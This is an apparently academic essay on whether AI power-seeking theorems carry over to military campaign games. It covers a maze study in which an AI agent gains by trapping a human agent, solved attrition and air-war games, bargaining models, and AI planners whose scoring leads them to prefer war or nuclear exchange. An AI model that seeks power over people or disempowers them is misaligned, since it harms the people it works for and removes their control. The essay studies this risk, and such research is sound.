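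In the reserve example, this measure includes a drawback of keeping options open that POWER misses. Suppose the enemy normally leaves the roads alone but could close the commander's best two. If she holds, he can reduce her average result from 3/4 to 1/4, so he has a power of 1/2 over her, but he has none if she commits. Subtracting $\lambda$ times this power makes holding worth $\tfrac34-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ on average, which beats the 1/2 from committing only if $\lambda$ is below 1/2. $\lambda$ can also stand for the probability that he closes the two roads. Li and Dennis prove a similar equivalence for longer games, but their experiments cover only cooperative tasks.

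### Two agents in a maze

Turner and colleagues left open whether agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo looked for evidence by computing the POWER of two agents in small simulated worlds. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), the world is a maze of 31 cells on a seven-by-seven grid. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI.

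Agent H learns first, finding the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions while Agent A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze Agent H's policies and let Agent A find its best policy against each of them, for its own randomly drawn rewards. They chose this order because they assume a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human would seem to stand still. They then average the reward each agent gets from every starting position. Agent A's average is over optimal values, as in the original definition of POWER, while Agent H's is over the values of policies that were optimal before Agent A learned to respond.

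Each agent's rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other agent's. Agent A's goals therefore don't include harming Agent H, unlike those of the informed enemy, who closes roads out of hostility.

Harris and Suo nevertheless found that positions with high POWER for one agent tended to have low POWER for the other. They measured this with a correlation across all positions, where −1 would mean perfect opposition and 0 no linear relation. They varied the discount rate, and they also compared a maze in which the agents could occupy the same cell with one in which they could not:

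| Discount rate | Agents may share a cell (961 states) | Agents may not share a cell (930 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

At a discount rate of 0.1, the agents care mainly about their next few moves. When they can share cells, Agent H has more POWER if Agent A is in a corridor (0.680 in one pair of positions) than if Agent A is at a junction (0.653), where Agent A has more choices. When they can't share cells, the order reverses (0.640 in the corridor and 0.651 at the junction), because in the corridor Agent A is right beside Agent H and blocks its way. Both agents lose POWER when they are next to each other, so they have a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation becomes less negative.

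At a discount rate of 0.99, the rule against sharing cells has the opposite effect. Agent A has its highest POWER when Agent H is inside a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner and Agent A is two steps from blocking the exit. Agent H's POWER is much lower in that position. In other tests, Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared rather abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9. A patient agent with no hostile aim can therefore gain from being able to trap another, which gives some support to Turner and colleagues' suspicion about what power-seeking does to others.

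The design probably exaggerates the conflict because it gives each combination of the two agents' positions its own random reward. Whenever Agent A moves, the value of every cell changes for Agent H. The agents therefore interfere with each other even when they can share cells and never block each other's way. This may also explain why trapping the other agent is useful, since an agent that controls where the other one stands can steer towards more of the combinations that give it high rewards. Armies do care where the enemy is, but their preferences are seldom this random. A commander who wants a town empty of enemy troops usually doesn't mind which surrounding field they withdraw to.

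Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs from anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They suggest testing other reward distributions, because real rewards are sparser than uniformly distributed ones. The correlations describe how valuable positions are to the two agents, not how often Agent A blocks the corridor.

For military purposes, the most serious limitation is that Agent H's policies are frozen. Agent A solves an ordinary MDP against each scripted policy, and Agent H never learns from what happens to it. A commander whose brigade had been trapped in a valley would post a guard at the exit the next time, or stay out of the valley.

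## What does optimal play look like in campaign games that have been solved?

When a move changes both sides' options, a planner has to solve the game, and mathematicians have done this for a few simple campaigns. In these games, each side repeatedly chooses between hitting targets that count towards its score and destroying enemy forces that could hit back. Destroying forces adds nothing to the score immediately but improves a side's later position, so it is the closest move in these games to seeking power.

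### Isaacs's war of attrition and attack

Rufus Isaacs worked at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s on differential games, in which the state changes continuously as the players act. He published the war game of attrition and attack in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. Benghebrid, Bouremani and Benterki (2024) solve it again by more rigorous methods in *On Isaac’s War Game of Attrition and Attack Using Dynamic Programming Approach*.

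Two nations, U and V, fight for a fixed time $T$ with forces $x_1$ and $x_2$. At every moment U spends a share $u$ of its force on destroying V's forces and the rest on direct attack. V divides its force in the same way, with a share $v$. (The paper's prose calls $u$ the intensity of attack and $v$ the effort at defence, but in its equations both are the shares spent on destroying enemy forces.) The forces change at the rates

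$$\dot x_1=m_1-c_1\,v\,x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=m_2-c_2\,u\,x_1.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the rates at which the two nations produce new weapons. The number $c_1$ measures how effectively V's forces destroy U's, and $c_2$ how effectively U's destroy V's. V is the more effective side, so $c_1>c_2$. Only direct attack scores:

$$C=\int_0^T\big[(1-v)\,x_2-(1-u)\,x_1\big]\,dt.$$

V tries to maximize $C$ and U tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. A force of 100 that attacks for one day scores 100 for its side.

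### Working back from the last day

Let $\tau$ be the number of days remaining. With almost no time left, destroying enemy forces is not worthwhile, so both sides attack. Each surviving unit of U's force then scores 1 point a day until the end, so destroying one is worth $\tau$ points to V. One unit of V's force can destroy $c_1$ units a day, which is worth $c_1\tau$ points, compared with 1 point for attacking that day. V should therefore destroy U's forces while more than $1/c_1$ days remain, and then attack.

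U makes the same comparison, but it has to allow for what V's forces do earlier in the war. In the last stretch a unit of V's force is worth $\tau$, because it only attacks. Before that, each unit destroys $c_1$ units of U's force a day, and each of those would have scored until the end. Counting back from the end, the value of one unit of V's force is

$$p(\tau)=\frac1{c_1}+\int_{1/c_1}^{\tau}c_1 s\,ds=\frac{c_1\tau^2}{2}+\frac1{2c_1}.$$

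U should switch to attack when $c_2\,p(\tau)=1$, which gives

$$\tau=\frac1{c_1}\sqrt{\frac{2c_1}{c_2}-1}.$$

When more time than this remains, both sides destroy enemy units. Units on both sides are always worth more earlier in the campaign, so there are no other switches. Benghebrid and colleagues find the same two switching times, but they prove optimality only for the last two of the three phases.

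Suppose that $c_1$ is 0.10 per day, $c_2$ is 0.05 per day, and the war lasts 60 days. U, the less effective side, switches to attacking first, with 17.3 days left, and V switches with 10 days left. If V's forces had only attacked throughout, U would have switched with 20 days left. U keeps destroying V's forces for another 2.7 days because they are also destroying U's forces.

Neither formula contains the size of the forces or the rate of production, so both sides could write their schedules before the war. The score still depends on the forces. Suppose each nation starts with 100 units, U produces 10 a day, and V produces 5. In the opening phase, each side destroys exactly what the other produces, and both forces stay at 100. After both have switched to attack on schedule, each finishes with about 187 units. U scores 2,065 and V scores 1,616, so U wins by 449.

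V would do far worse if it kept destroying U's forces until the last day. It would finish with 187 units to U's 25 but lose by 1,299 because it had never attacked. Attacking from the first day would be no better, because U's force would grow without losses and, if U kept to its schedule, would wipe out V's by day 20.

All this assumes that both forces survive. If V starts with 110 units instead of 100 and both sides keep to the schedule, V's small advantage grows until U's force disappears on day 38, before either side was due to switch. The formulas no longer apply after that. Benghebrid and colleagues distinguish several cases by the forces left at the end, and note that Isaacs studied only the one in which U's switching formula holds. For some of the other cases, they have no explicit formula for when the second-to-last phase of the war begins, and rely on numerical simulation.

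### The end date and the aim

In a war of less than 10 days, neither side should destroy any enemy forces. In a 15-day war, V destroys U's forces for the first 5 days, while U attacks throughout. V spends 83 per cent of a 60-day war destroying U's forces, and 98 per cent of a 600-day war. The length of the war therefore determines how much effort goes into gaining an advantage, even though the aim stays the same.

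A fixed date for switching from destruction to attack also requires both sides to know when the war will end. Suppose instead that the war has the same chance of ending every day, so both sides always expect another 20 days, and that U attacks every day. Each unit of U's force that V destroys then saves V an expected 20 points, so a day of destruction is worth 2 points for each of V's units, while a day of attack is worth 1. This comparison stays the same every day, so V should keep destroying U's forces until none are left. If both sides always expected another 5 days, V should attack from the start. Neither case has a fixed date for switching. A constant discount rate amounts to the same assumption, as in Summers's interceptor model. An AI planner given a discount rate of 0.95 instead of an end date would therefore have a reason to keep destroying enemy forces as long as any remained.

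The aim also affects the schedule. If V's attacks count double, V compares $c_1\tau$ with 2 instead of 1, and destroying V's units is worth twice as much to U. The game then works as if the two effectiveness rates were 0.05 and 0.10 instead of 0.10 and 0.05, so the sides exchange schedules. If each unit that survives to the end is worth 5 points, the calculation is the same as if the final attack lasted 5 more days, and both sides switch 5 days later. The table gives results for several zero-sum aims, which hold as long as both forces survive.

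| What counts towards the result | V attacks in the last | U attacks in the last |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' attacks, equally | 10 days | 17.3 days |
| Both sides' attacks, V's counting double | 17.3 days | 10 days |
| V's attacks only | 20 days | never attacks |
| Both sides' attacks, plus 5 points per surviving unit | 5 days | 12.3 days |
| Both sides' attacks, plus 25 points per surviving unit | never attacks | never attacks |

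In a 60-day war, every one of these aims requires both sides to spend the first 40 days destroying enemy forces. This is instrumental convergence, but only over a narrow range of zero-sum aims. In a 9-day war, the aims no longer all require the same play, even on the first day. The last row is the only one in which strength is all that matters, because the game's designer valued surviving forces so highly that using them for anything else never improves the score.

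### Air campaigns at RAND

Taylor (1970) points out in *Application of Differential Games to Problems of Military Conflict* that Isaacs's game is the continuous version of several RAND models of air power in which the sides move in turns or strikes. Some of this work began with trial and error. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls an air-war game that RAND staff first played on an analogue computer. They then ran a large sample of strategies on an IBM 701 and picked out the best by inspection, before anyone solved a simplified version mathematically.

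Dresher (1954), in *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign*, considered a campaign with a fixed number of strikes, in which aircraft could fly "counterair" missions against the enemy's air force or "countersurface" missions against ground targets. He derived the optimal tactics as a function of the attrition rates, which play the same role as $c_1$ and $c_2$. Fulkerson and Johnson (1957), in *A Tactical Air Game*, solved finite and infinite campaigns in which both sides have the same attrition rates. Leger (1979), in *An Examination and Evaluation of the Concepts of the Tactical Air War*, summarises their finite solution as attacking airbases up to a certain period and giving the army close support from then on. Isaacs's game has the same pattern.

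Adding air defence makes optimal play more complicated. In Berkovitz and Dresher (1959), *A Game-Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, each side divides its aircraft among three tasks at every strike. Counter-air missions destroy enemy aircraft, air-defence missions reduce the damage from the enemy's counter-air missions, and only support of the ground forces contributes to the payoff. According to Leger, optimal play depends on whether one air force is more than 2.7 times as large as the other. Below that ratio, aircraft go to air defence and counter-air missions. Above it, one kind of optimal plan splits the force among all three tasks, and the other commits the whole force to a single task chosen at random.

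A year later, the same two mathematicians gave each side bombers and fighters in *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (1960). Bombers could attack the enemy's air force or support the army, and fighters could defend against bombers or support the army. In optimal play, both sides randomise in the early strikes and put everything into ground support in the last ones.

A small example shows why the need for randomness disappears towards the end. Suppose an attacker's bombers can raid an airfield or deliver 2 tons of bombs to the front. The defender's fighters can protect the airfield, which stops a raid completely, or deliver 1 ton to the front. Early in the campaign, an undefended raid destroys aircraft that would later have delivered 4 tons. The attacker's gains, in tons, are as follows:

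| | Fighters defend | Fighters support the army |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers raid | 0 | 3 |
| Bombers support the army | 2 | 1 |

Optimal play uses mixed strategies. The attacker raids a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the time, which gives the attacker 1.5 tons on average. On the last strike, a raid gains nothing because the aircraft it destroys would have flown no later missions, so the bombers should support the army whatever the fighters do. The fighters then have no raid to stop and should also support the army.

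Isaacs's game never requires randomness, even early on. Taylor explains that in games of this kind, the formula each side optimises at a given moment is a sum of two parts, one containing only its own decision and the other only its opponent's, so neither side has to guess what the other is doing at that moment. In the air games, each side does have to guess, because a fighter on air defence is useful only if a bomber comes.

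### OPTSA

By the 1970s, analysts were solving more detailed air games by computer. *Revised OPTSA Model* (Anderson, Bracken and Schwartz, 1975) describes one such program from the Institute for Defense Analyses. OPTSA, short for "optimal sortie allocation", calculates what percentage of each side's general-purpose aircraft should fly each of three missions: supporting troops, attacking airbases and intercepting enemy aircraft. A campaign has up to three periods. At the start of each period, both sides simultaneously choose an allocation from a list, and must keep to it until the period ends. The choice may be random and may depend on what both sides did earlier.

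To find the payoffs, the program simulates the air and ground war day by day, in enough detail to include the fact that an attacker cannot tell an occupied aircraft shelter from an empty one. It then solves the game backwards, finding the best play in the last period for every possible history, using the resulting minimax values as payoffs for the period before, and repeating the process for the first period. With $n$ allocations and three periods, there are $n^6$ possible campaigns and $n^4+n^2+1$ games to solve. Ten allocations would mean a million campaigns and 10,101 games. Anderson and colleagues' main improvement was to skip most of the campaigns whose outcomes were not needed for the solution, which reduced the computing time by an order of magnitude.

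The user chooses what to optimise. The options include the position of the front line, the difference between the two sides' total firepower over the war, the difference in air firepower alone, the difference in surviving aircraft, and a weighted combination of air measures. Anderson and colleagues warn that optimising the same data for different measures can yield "widely different optimal strategies", which is evidence against most goals leading to the same behaviour in this model.

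The options include surviving aircraft, and the table for Isaacs's game shows how valuing survivors can change optimal play. TAC CONTENDER, a US Air Force model of the same period, had a similar feature. According to Leger, its payoff was the difference in tons of bombs delivered plus a term for the force's potential value on the day after the campaign. This term makes sense if the war might continue, because without it aircraft would count for nothing after the last day. But it also rewards strength directly, so if such a program conserves its air force, that is not evidence that strength is useful for every aim.

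### Is early destruction a form of power-seeking?

In Isaacs's 60-day war, V gives up 50 days of scoring to weaken its enemy. An observer who saw only the first 40 days might conclude that V cared only about military superiority. The power-seeking theorems don't directly explain this behaviour, because they explain a preference by counting the goals that favour it, and V has a single goal. V decides whether to destroy enemy forces by comparing $c_1\tau$ with 1, and chooses not to when too little time is left or its weapons are too ineffective.

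In the zero-sum version of the theorem, a player gains, for most reward functions, when the opponent loses options and nothing else changes. This does not supply the missing explanation, because destroying U's forces takes options away from U but also makes V lose a day of scoring. That day hardly matters in a very long war, which the theorems handle best, but in a 60-day war it determines the date of the switch.

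V also acts for reasons other than increasing its own power. Between days 43 and 50, U's forces are attacking and do no damage to V's. V keeps destroying them only because each unit destroyed would have scored for U. Destroying them adds nothing to V's own force, which grows by 5 a day whatever V does. When only V's attacks count toward the score, V's play is closer to the usual argument for self-preservation. V then destroys U's forces purely to protect its own, and does so for 40 days, but stops 20 days before the war ends.

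The fixed end date also makes the shutdown corollary inapplicable, since it concerns agents that can choose which final state to enter, or avoid one by going elsewhere. In Isaacs's game the war ends on day 60 whatever either side does, so neither can prolong it to stay in existence. Taylor studies battles that end when the fighting reaches a certain state, such as the destruction of one side, and finds that the choice between this and a fixed duration can change the optimal tactics. An ending that one side could reach by its best play may also be one that its opponent can block, and Taylor suggests calling such endings "blockable". *Some Differential Games of Tactical Interest*, a later paper on the same kind of game, likewise needed a new solution concept. Each side in these battles does have a reason to fight for survival, but its enemy has as much influence over whether it survives as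 it does.

Studies with no active opponent also show how much the best plan depends on the commander's exact aim. In *An Examination of the Effects of the Criterion Functional on Optimal Fire-Support*, Taylor and Brown consider infantry advancing on two enemy positions while artillery fires on the defenders. The commander must decide how to divide the artillery fire until the infantry arrives, when the guns must stop. If the aim is to break through in one place, as measured by a weighted average of the force ratios at the two positions, all the guns should fire at one position throughout. If the aim is an overall advantage in surviving troops, the best plan has two phases and may divide the fire between the positions. Even using the ratio of surviving forces instead of the difference can change when the plan switches phases, sometimes significantly. In related problems, Taylor found that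 if the commander values each type of target in proportion to the rate at which it kills her own troops, her target priorities never change.

### What the solved games leave out

Isaacs's two nations see each other's forces perfectly and can use any unit against any target. Chance plays no part, and a unit is as effective on day 60 as on day 1. Holding units in reserve has no benefit because an idle unit only wastes a day, so the decision at the centre of the bridge example never arises. A nation also cannot increase its own production, which would be the most direct way to gather strength. Mjelde (1983), in *A War of Area Attrition and Aimed Attack Properties of Optimal Strategies*, comes a little closer with a game in which successful attrition reduces the enemy's supply of weapons, but this too only weakens the opponent.

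The air games have similar gaps. Leger regards tons of bombs delivered as a poor substitute for the result of the ground war, which decides the battle. OPTSA modelled the ground war, and Leger considers it the only program of its kind guaranteed to find an exact solution. That exactness made it slow and limited it to three periods. It also had no missions for escorting bombers or suppressing air defences. A competing program, DYGAM, could handle 90 periods by approximating the payoffs, but it modelled only one type of aircraft.

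Taylor calls his own combat models "too simple to be taken literally" and proposes using them to generate hypotheses for simulations or field experiments. Dalkey had said much the same at RAND six years earlier, adding that real engagements are too rare to serve as tests and that manoeuvres are usually ambiguous. He also thought that zero-sum games suited battles and tactical problems but generally not wars, since both sides can lose disastrously in a nuclear war.

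## What changes when war is not zero-sum?

Dalkey warned that both sides can lose disastrously in a nuclear war, and a milder form of this warning applies to nearly every war. War kills soldiers, uses up money and ruins towns on both sides, whoever wins, so it is usually a general-sum game. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats completely opposed interests as a special case, which would arise in a war of extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He takes winning to mean gaining by one's own values, which a government can do by bargaining or by avoiding damage that would hurt both sides. In a later preface, he recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had always known that enemies can have interests in common, but had thought of those interests as separate from the conflict until he read the book.

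### Settlements that both sides prefer to war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard example. Two states have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight a war that gives it an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $0.5\times100-20=30$ dollars to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each at least $31.

More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1, let $p$ be the probability that state A wins, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two sides' costs. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer a settlement to war whenever A's share lies between

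$$p-c_A\quad\text{and}\quad p+c_B.$$

Fearon's bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. It exists because war destroys something that the two sides could have shared. He assumes that the stake is divisible and that leaders are not risk-seeking. He finds both assumptions reasonable, though he grants that nationalism has made territory harder to divide.

Wars happen anyway, and Fearon looks for reasons why rational governments might fail to agree on a settlement within the range. One is that each side knows things about its own forces that it has good reason to hide. A state's strength improves its settlement only if the other side believes in it, but revealing that strength often makes it less useful in battle. If both states in the example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. In 1904 Russian leaders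 thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions by proving how good its army was, but explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Extra options never lower the payoff a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game, but they can harm a player in a general-sum game. The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver who chooses the row.

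| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves with probability $q$, swerving pays $3q+(1-q)$ on average and going straight pays $4q$. These are equal when $q$ is 1/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time and gets 2 on average, and they collide a quarter of the time.

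Now suppose one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other driver watches. He can swerve and get 1, or go straight and get 0, so he swerves. She gets 4 because she can no longer swerve.

An army that burns the bridges behind it does something similar. Schelling describes such a commitment as a visible and irreversible reduction in some of one's own payoffs. In one of his examples, a player raises his payoff from 2 to 5 by attaching a penalty of 5 to one of his two actions. He adds that moving first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game between rational, fully informed players.

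As in zero-sum games, removing some of a player's actions in a general-sum game never raises the payoff that player can guarantee. Deng and Conitzer (2017) use this inequality in *Disarmament Games*. In Chicken, for example, a driver with a steering wheel can guarantee 1 by swerving, but without it she can guarantee only 0. In a zero-sum game between capable players, the guaranteed payoff is also what a player ends up with. Chicken is not zero-sum, and losing the steering wheel raises the driver's actual payoff from 2 to 4 even though it lowers her guarantee.

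The exchange argument for zero-sum games relied on the two being the same, so it proves nothing here. One can still count goals. Keep the other driver's payoffs as they are, and assign 4, 3, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes for the first driver in all 24 possible ways. Against a driver who follows a script, she never does better by throwing away the wheel. Against one who knows her goal and responds to it, keeping the wheel is better under 13 of the goals, throwing it away is better under 5, and 6 make no difference. (Some of these games have several equilibria. The count uses the one that both drivers prefer, or the mixed one if they disagree.)

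A majority of the goals, 13 of the 24, still favours keeping the option, but these 13 are strange goals. Ten of them do not rank the collision last, and the other three prefer giving way to having the other driver give way. Only three of the 24 goals have neither oddity, and all three favour throwing the wheel away.

The wheel does its owner no harm if she can throw it out visibly and before the other driver does the same. Schelling puts such moves into an enlarged game. If each side starts with two choices, letting one player commit gives one side twelve strategies and the other eight. The danger is that both will commit. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines two people who bargain by post with offers that bind them on signature. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, making a deal impossible. He also mentions sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change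 in time. An AI planner with locked orders would be such an agent, and if two enemies each had one, neither could swerve.

POWER does not capture any of this, because it takes the other players' strategies as given. Losing an action can then only lower a player's best result or leave it unchanged. The missing steering wheel helps only because it changes what the other driver does. In the comments on Stavrianos and Turner's post, Turner raises this example, calls the problem intriguing and sets it aside as "out of scope".

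Information can also hurt the player who has it. In Tarsney's decision trees, free reconnaissance could only add to an agent's options. But *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) notes that when moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. In the game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if he knows the other driver's eyes are shut.

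Sometimes both sides gain by giving up options. Deng and Conitzer start from a prisoner's dilemma. Two players would each get 3 by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Deng and Conitzer then add a third action, "painful", which is worse still. If the row player gives up defecting, her best response to a defector is the painful action, which gives both players 0.5. The column player then does better to give up defecting too, because both will then cooperate and get 3.

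Without the painful action, this fails because the player who disarmed second would rather exploit the one who disarmed first. Deng and Conitzer solve this by letting the players lower their maximum probability of defecting in many small steps, with a random stopping point, so no player knows which step is the last.

### When getting stronger makes a state worse off

Giving up options is a deliberate tactic, but gaining strength can backfire even on a state that isn't using it, because other states see it growing and attack before it has finished. Fearon's model of preventive war formalizes this.

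Each year two states divide something worth 1. State A makes a demand, and state B either accepts it or goes to war, and whoever wins the war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is $p_1$ this year and will be $p_2$ from next year, as both sides know. Once A is stronger it will ask for more, and no authority can hold it to a promise not to. The most A can do for B is to demand nothing this year. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, even that is not enough, and B attacks at once, if

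$$\gamma p_2-p_1>c_B(1-\gamma)^2.$$

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the whole stream of yearly stakes is worth 10, and that a war reduces each side's total value by 2. The last column gives the total value to A.

| A's chance of winning a war | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout | A gets 0.6 a year | 6 |
| 0.4, then 0.45, as B expects | A gets 0.15 this year, then 0.65 a year | 6 |
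| 0.4, then 0.7, as B expects | B attacks this year | 2 |
| 0.4, then 0.7, which B learns only next year | A gets 0.6 this year, then 0.9 a year | 8.7 |
| 0.7 throughout | A gets 0.9 a year | 9 |

A benefits greatly from strength it already has but gains nothing from strength that B can see coming, even if war is avoided, because A has to make concessions now in exchange for its later gains. Above a chance of about 0.467 next year, no concession is large enough to prevent war, and A loses 4 compared with not growing at all, so it would do better to cap its own forces. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or limit its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, in this way. The fourth row is less reassuring, since it implies that A has a strong reason to build up in secret.

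B goes to war because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon finds some of this in 1914, when German leaders worried about growing Russian power, though he thinks the worry made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself. He also discusses the Winter War of 1939. Stalin seems to have wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Stalin's demand was resource acquisition much as Omohundro described it, and it may have helped bring on a costly war that both sides wanted to avoid.

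None of this makes war predictable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

The kind of strength matters as well as the amount. In the $100 example, if new missiles give whichever side strikes first a 60 per cent chance of winning, a settlement must give each side more than $40 to keep both from attacking, where $30 was enough before. At 70 per cent, each side must get more than $50, so no split is safe. Each side would still prefer an even split to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Powell (2006) traces preventive war, first strikes and disputes over sources of future power to the same basic mechanism.

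Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes a related problem for states with no wish to expand. He uses the term "security dilemma" for the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British navy had always been able to threaten German trade and colonies.

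Other states can respond to a strong neighbour by arming or by joining together. Jervis writes that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger and more secure unit. If a country expands its army from 60 divisions to 90, and three neighbours with 40 divisions each ally against it, it faces 120 divisions at once instead of 40. A model with one agent and fixed dynamics would include the 30 extra divisions but not the neighbours' response.

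### The case for strength

Fearon's figures also support the opposite view. If state A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent and neither side gains by striking first, the bargaining range moves from $30–$70 to $50–$90, and A can expect a better settlement without fighting. In the yearly model, a state that has always been strong gets 9, while a weaker one gets 6. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, points out that a country with enough military force may not need to bargain, because it can take some of what it wants and keep what it has. An army is usually useful to a government whether it wants a province, a trade treaty or simply to be left alone.

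Safety can also make a state less dangerous to others. Jervis contrasts Britain with Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could safely wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and claimed a right to interfere in their internal affairs. Jervis thinks the best arrangement is one in which a state would not suffer much if others cheated it, but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down. In his account, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Minefields and air-raid shelters are more clearly defensive than bombers.

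Deterrence, the strongest argument for power, has limits. Schelling notes that a threat of destruction works only if the enemy expects to be spared when he complies. If one side becomes too good at surprise attack, the enemy may strike first to avoid losing his weapons. If one side threatens to answer any offence with an all-out attack, an enemy who has decided to commit an offence has every reason to start with an all-out attack himself.

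The two views imply opposite responses to a crisis. If strength deters, a planner should bring up its reserves quickly and openly, and expect the other side to back down. If visible growth provokes, the same move may start the war, especially while the reserves are still in transit. Either outcome is possible in Fearon's model, depending largely on timing. Forces in place before the dispute help their owner, but forces that are visibly arriving may not. This is a problem for a campaign planner, which can mostly only move and mobilise forces in a crisis. A planner that accounted for the enemy's likely reaction would often choose less strength than it could have, or a kind of strength that threatens nobody.

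### An AI planner scored on victory

All of these reasons for restraint depend on what the planner counts. Suppose an AI planner is scored only on its side's probability of winning, not on the costs of war. It will then value war over the $100 at $50 and turn down an offer of $45, even though fighting is worth only $30 to its government after costs. If both sides use such planners, the only split both will accept is $50 each, instead of any split in the $30–$70 range.

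Scoring each outcome as one's own result minus the enemy's turns the war into a zero-sum game, and can lead a planner to choose a war that leaves both sides worse off. Suppose two sides dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war that would cost the planner's side $20 and the enemy $40. An even split gives each side $50. A war leaves the planner's side with $30 on average and the enemy with $10. The planner scores the split as 0 and the war as 20, so it fights, even though its own side ends up with $20 less on average than it would get from the split.

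In Chicken, the same score makes going straight the better choice for a driver whatever the other driver does. If the other driver swerves, she scores 3 by going straight and 0 by swerving. If he goes straight, she scores 0 by going straight and −3 by swerving. Two planners using this score would therefore collide every time, and each would count the crash as a draw. If both drivers tossed coins instead, their average payoff in the game would be 2.

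A single planner of this kind might help its owner. If the enemy knows how the planner is scored, he knows that it will not swerve, so he swerves and the owner gets 4. Schelling describes the same tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, where an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect. But the owner gains no advantage if the enemy never finds out how the planner is scored, and any advantage ends once the enemy acquires a similar planner.

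Military modellers do not have to treat every operation as zero-sum. *Game-theoretic modeling and control of a military air operation* (2001) uses non-zero-sum game theory and gives the attackers and defenders of a fixed target, such as a bridge, separate objectives. But separate objectives help only if they include what each side could lose. For example, a training game that ends when one side takes the bridge leaves out the cities that a wider war would destroy.

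The consequences are worst for a side that is losing. Suppose a limited defeat would mean a loss of 10 for the planner's country and a gain of 10 for the enemy, while a nuclear exchange would mean a loss of 100 for each. If the score is the country's outcome minus the enemy's, the defeat scores −20 and the exchange scores 0, so an optimal planner would choose the exchange. If the score counted only its own country's losses, the same planner would compare −10 with −100 and accept the defeat. Experiments would be needed to establish how trained systems behave in such crises.

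## Do the results reach AI planners that are trained and not optimal?

Developers make real AI planners by training, which adjusts a program until it does well on practice cases. These planners therefore overlook roads and misjudge what an ending is worth, which an optimal planner never does. To cover them, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with the weaker requirement that a planner be retargetable. This means that changing its parameters can turn its choices towards many different outcomes.

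### Planners that make mistakes

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision-maker by a function $f(X\mid\theta)$, the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The parameter is often a reward function, but it can be anything that affects the choice, even a number on a dial. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes and $B$ a larger one. The decision-maker is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ with multiple $n$ if there are $n$ permutations that meet three conditions whenever the parameter makes $A$ more likely than $B$:

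- Each permutation turns the parameter into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
- Each new parameter still belongs to the set under consideration.
- No two of the permutations ever produce the same parameter.

In every orbit, it then follows that

$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\;\ge\;n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(A\mid\theta')>f(B\mid\theta')\}.$$

In the reserve example, $A$ is the bridge and $B$ contains the town, the ridge and the withdrawal. The bridge's reward can be swapped with any of the other three, so $n$ is 3. The guarantee is then three to one, which matches the count of 18 to 6 for an optimal commander. The earlier theorem guaranteed only an even split or better.

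The count is the same for a planner that often gets the answer wrong. Suppose a hurried staff picks one of the four endings at random, wargames it and notes its value. It does this three times, possibly repeating an ending, and recommends the best one it has seen. If the bridge is the best of the four, the staff finds it with probability $1-(3/4)^3=37/64$, or 0.58, so it is more likely to commit than to hold. If the bridge is second-best, the staff recommends it with probability 19/64, or 0.30. Holding is therefore more likely in 18 of the 24 arrangements of the values, as before, even though the staff misses the best ending 42 per cent of the time.

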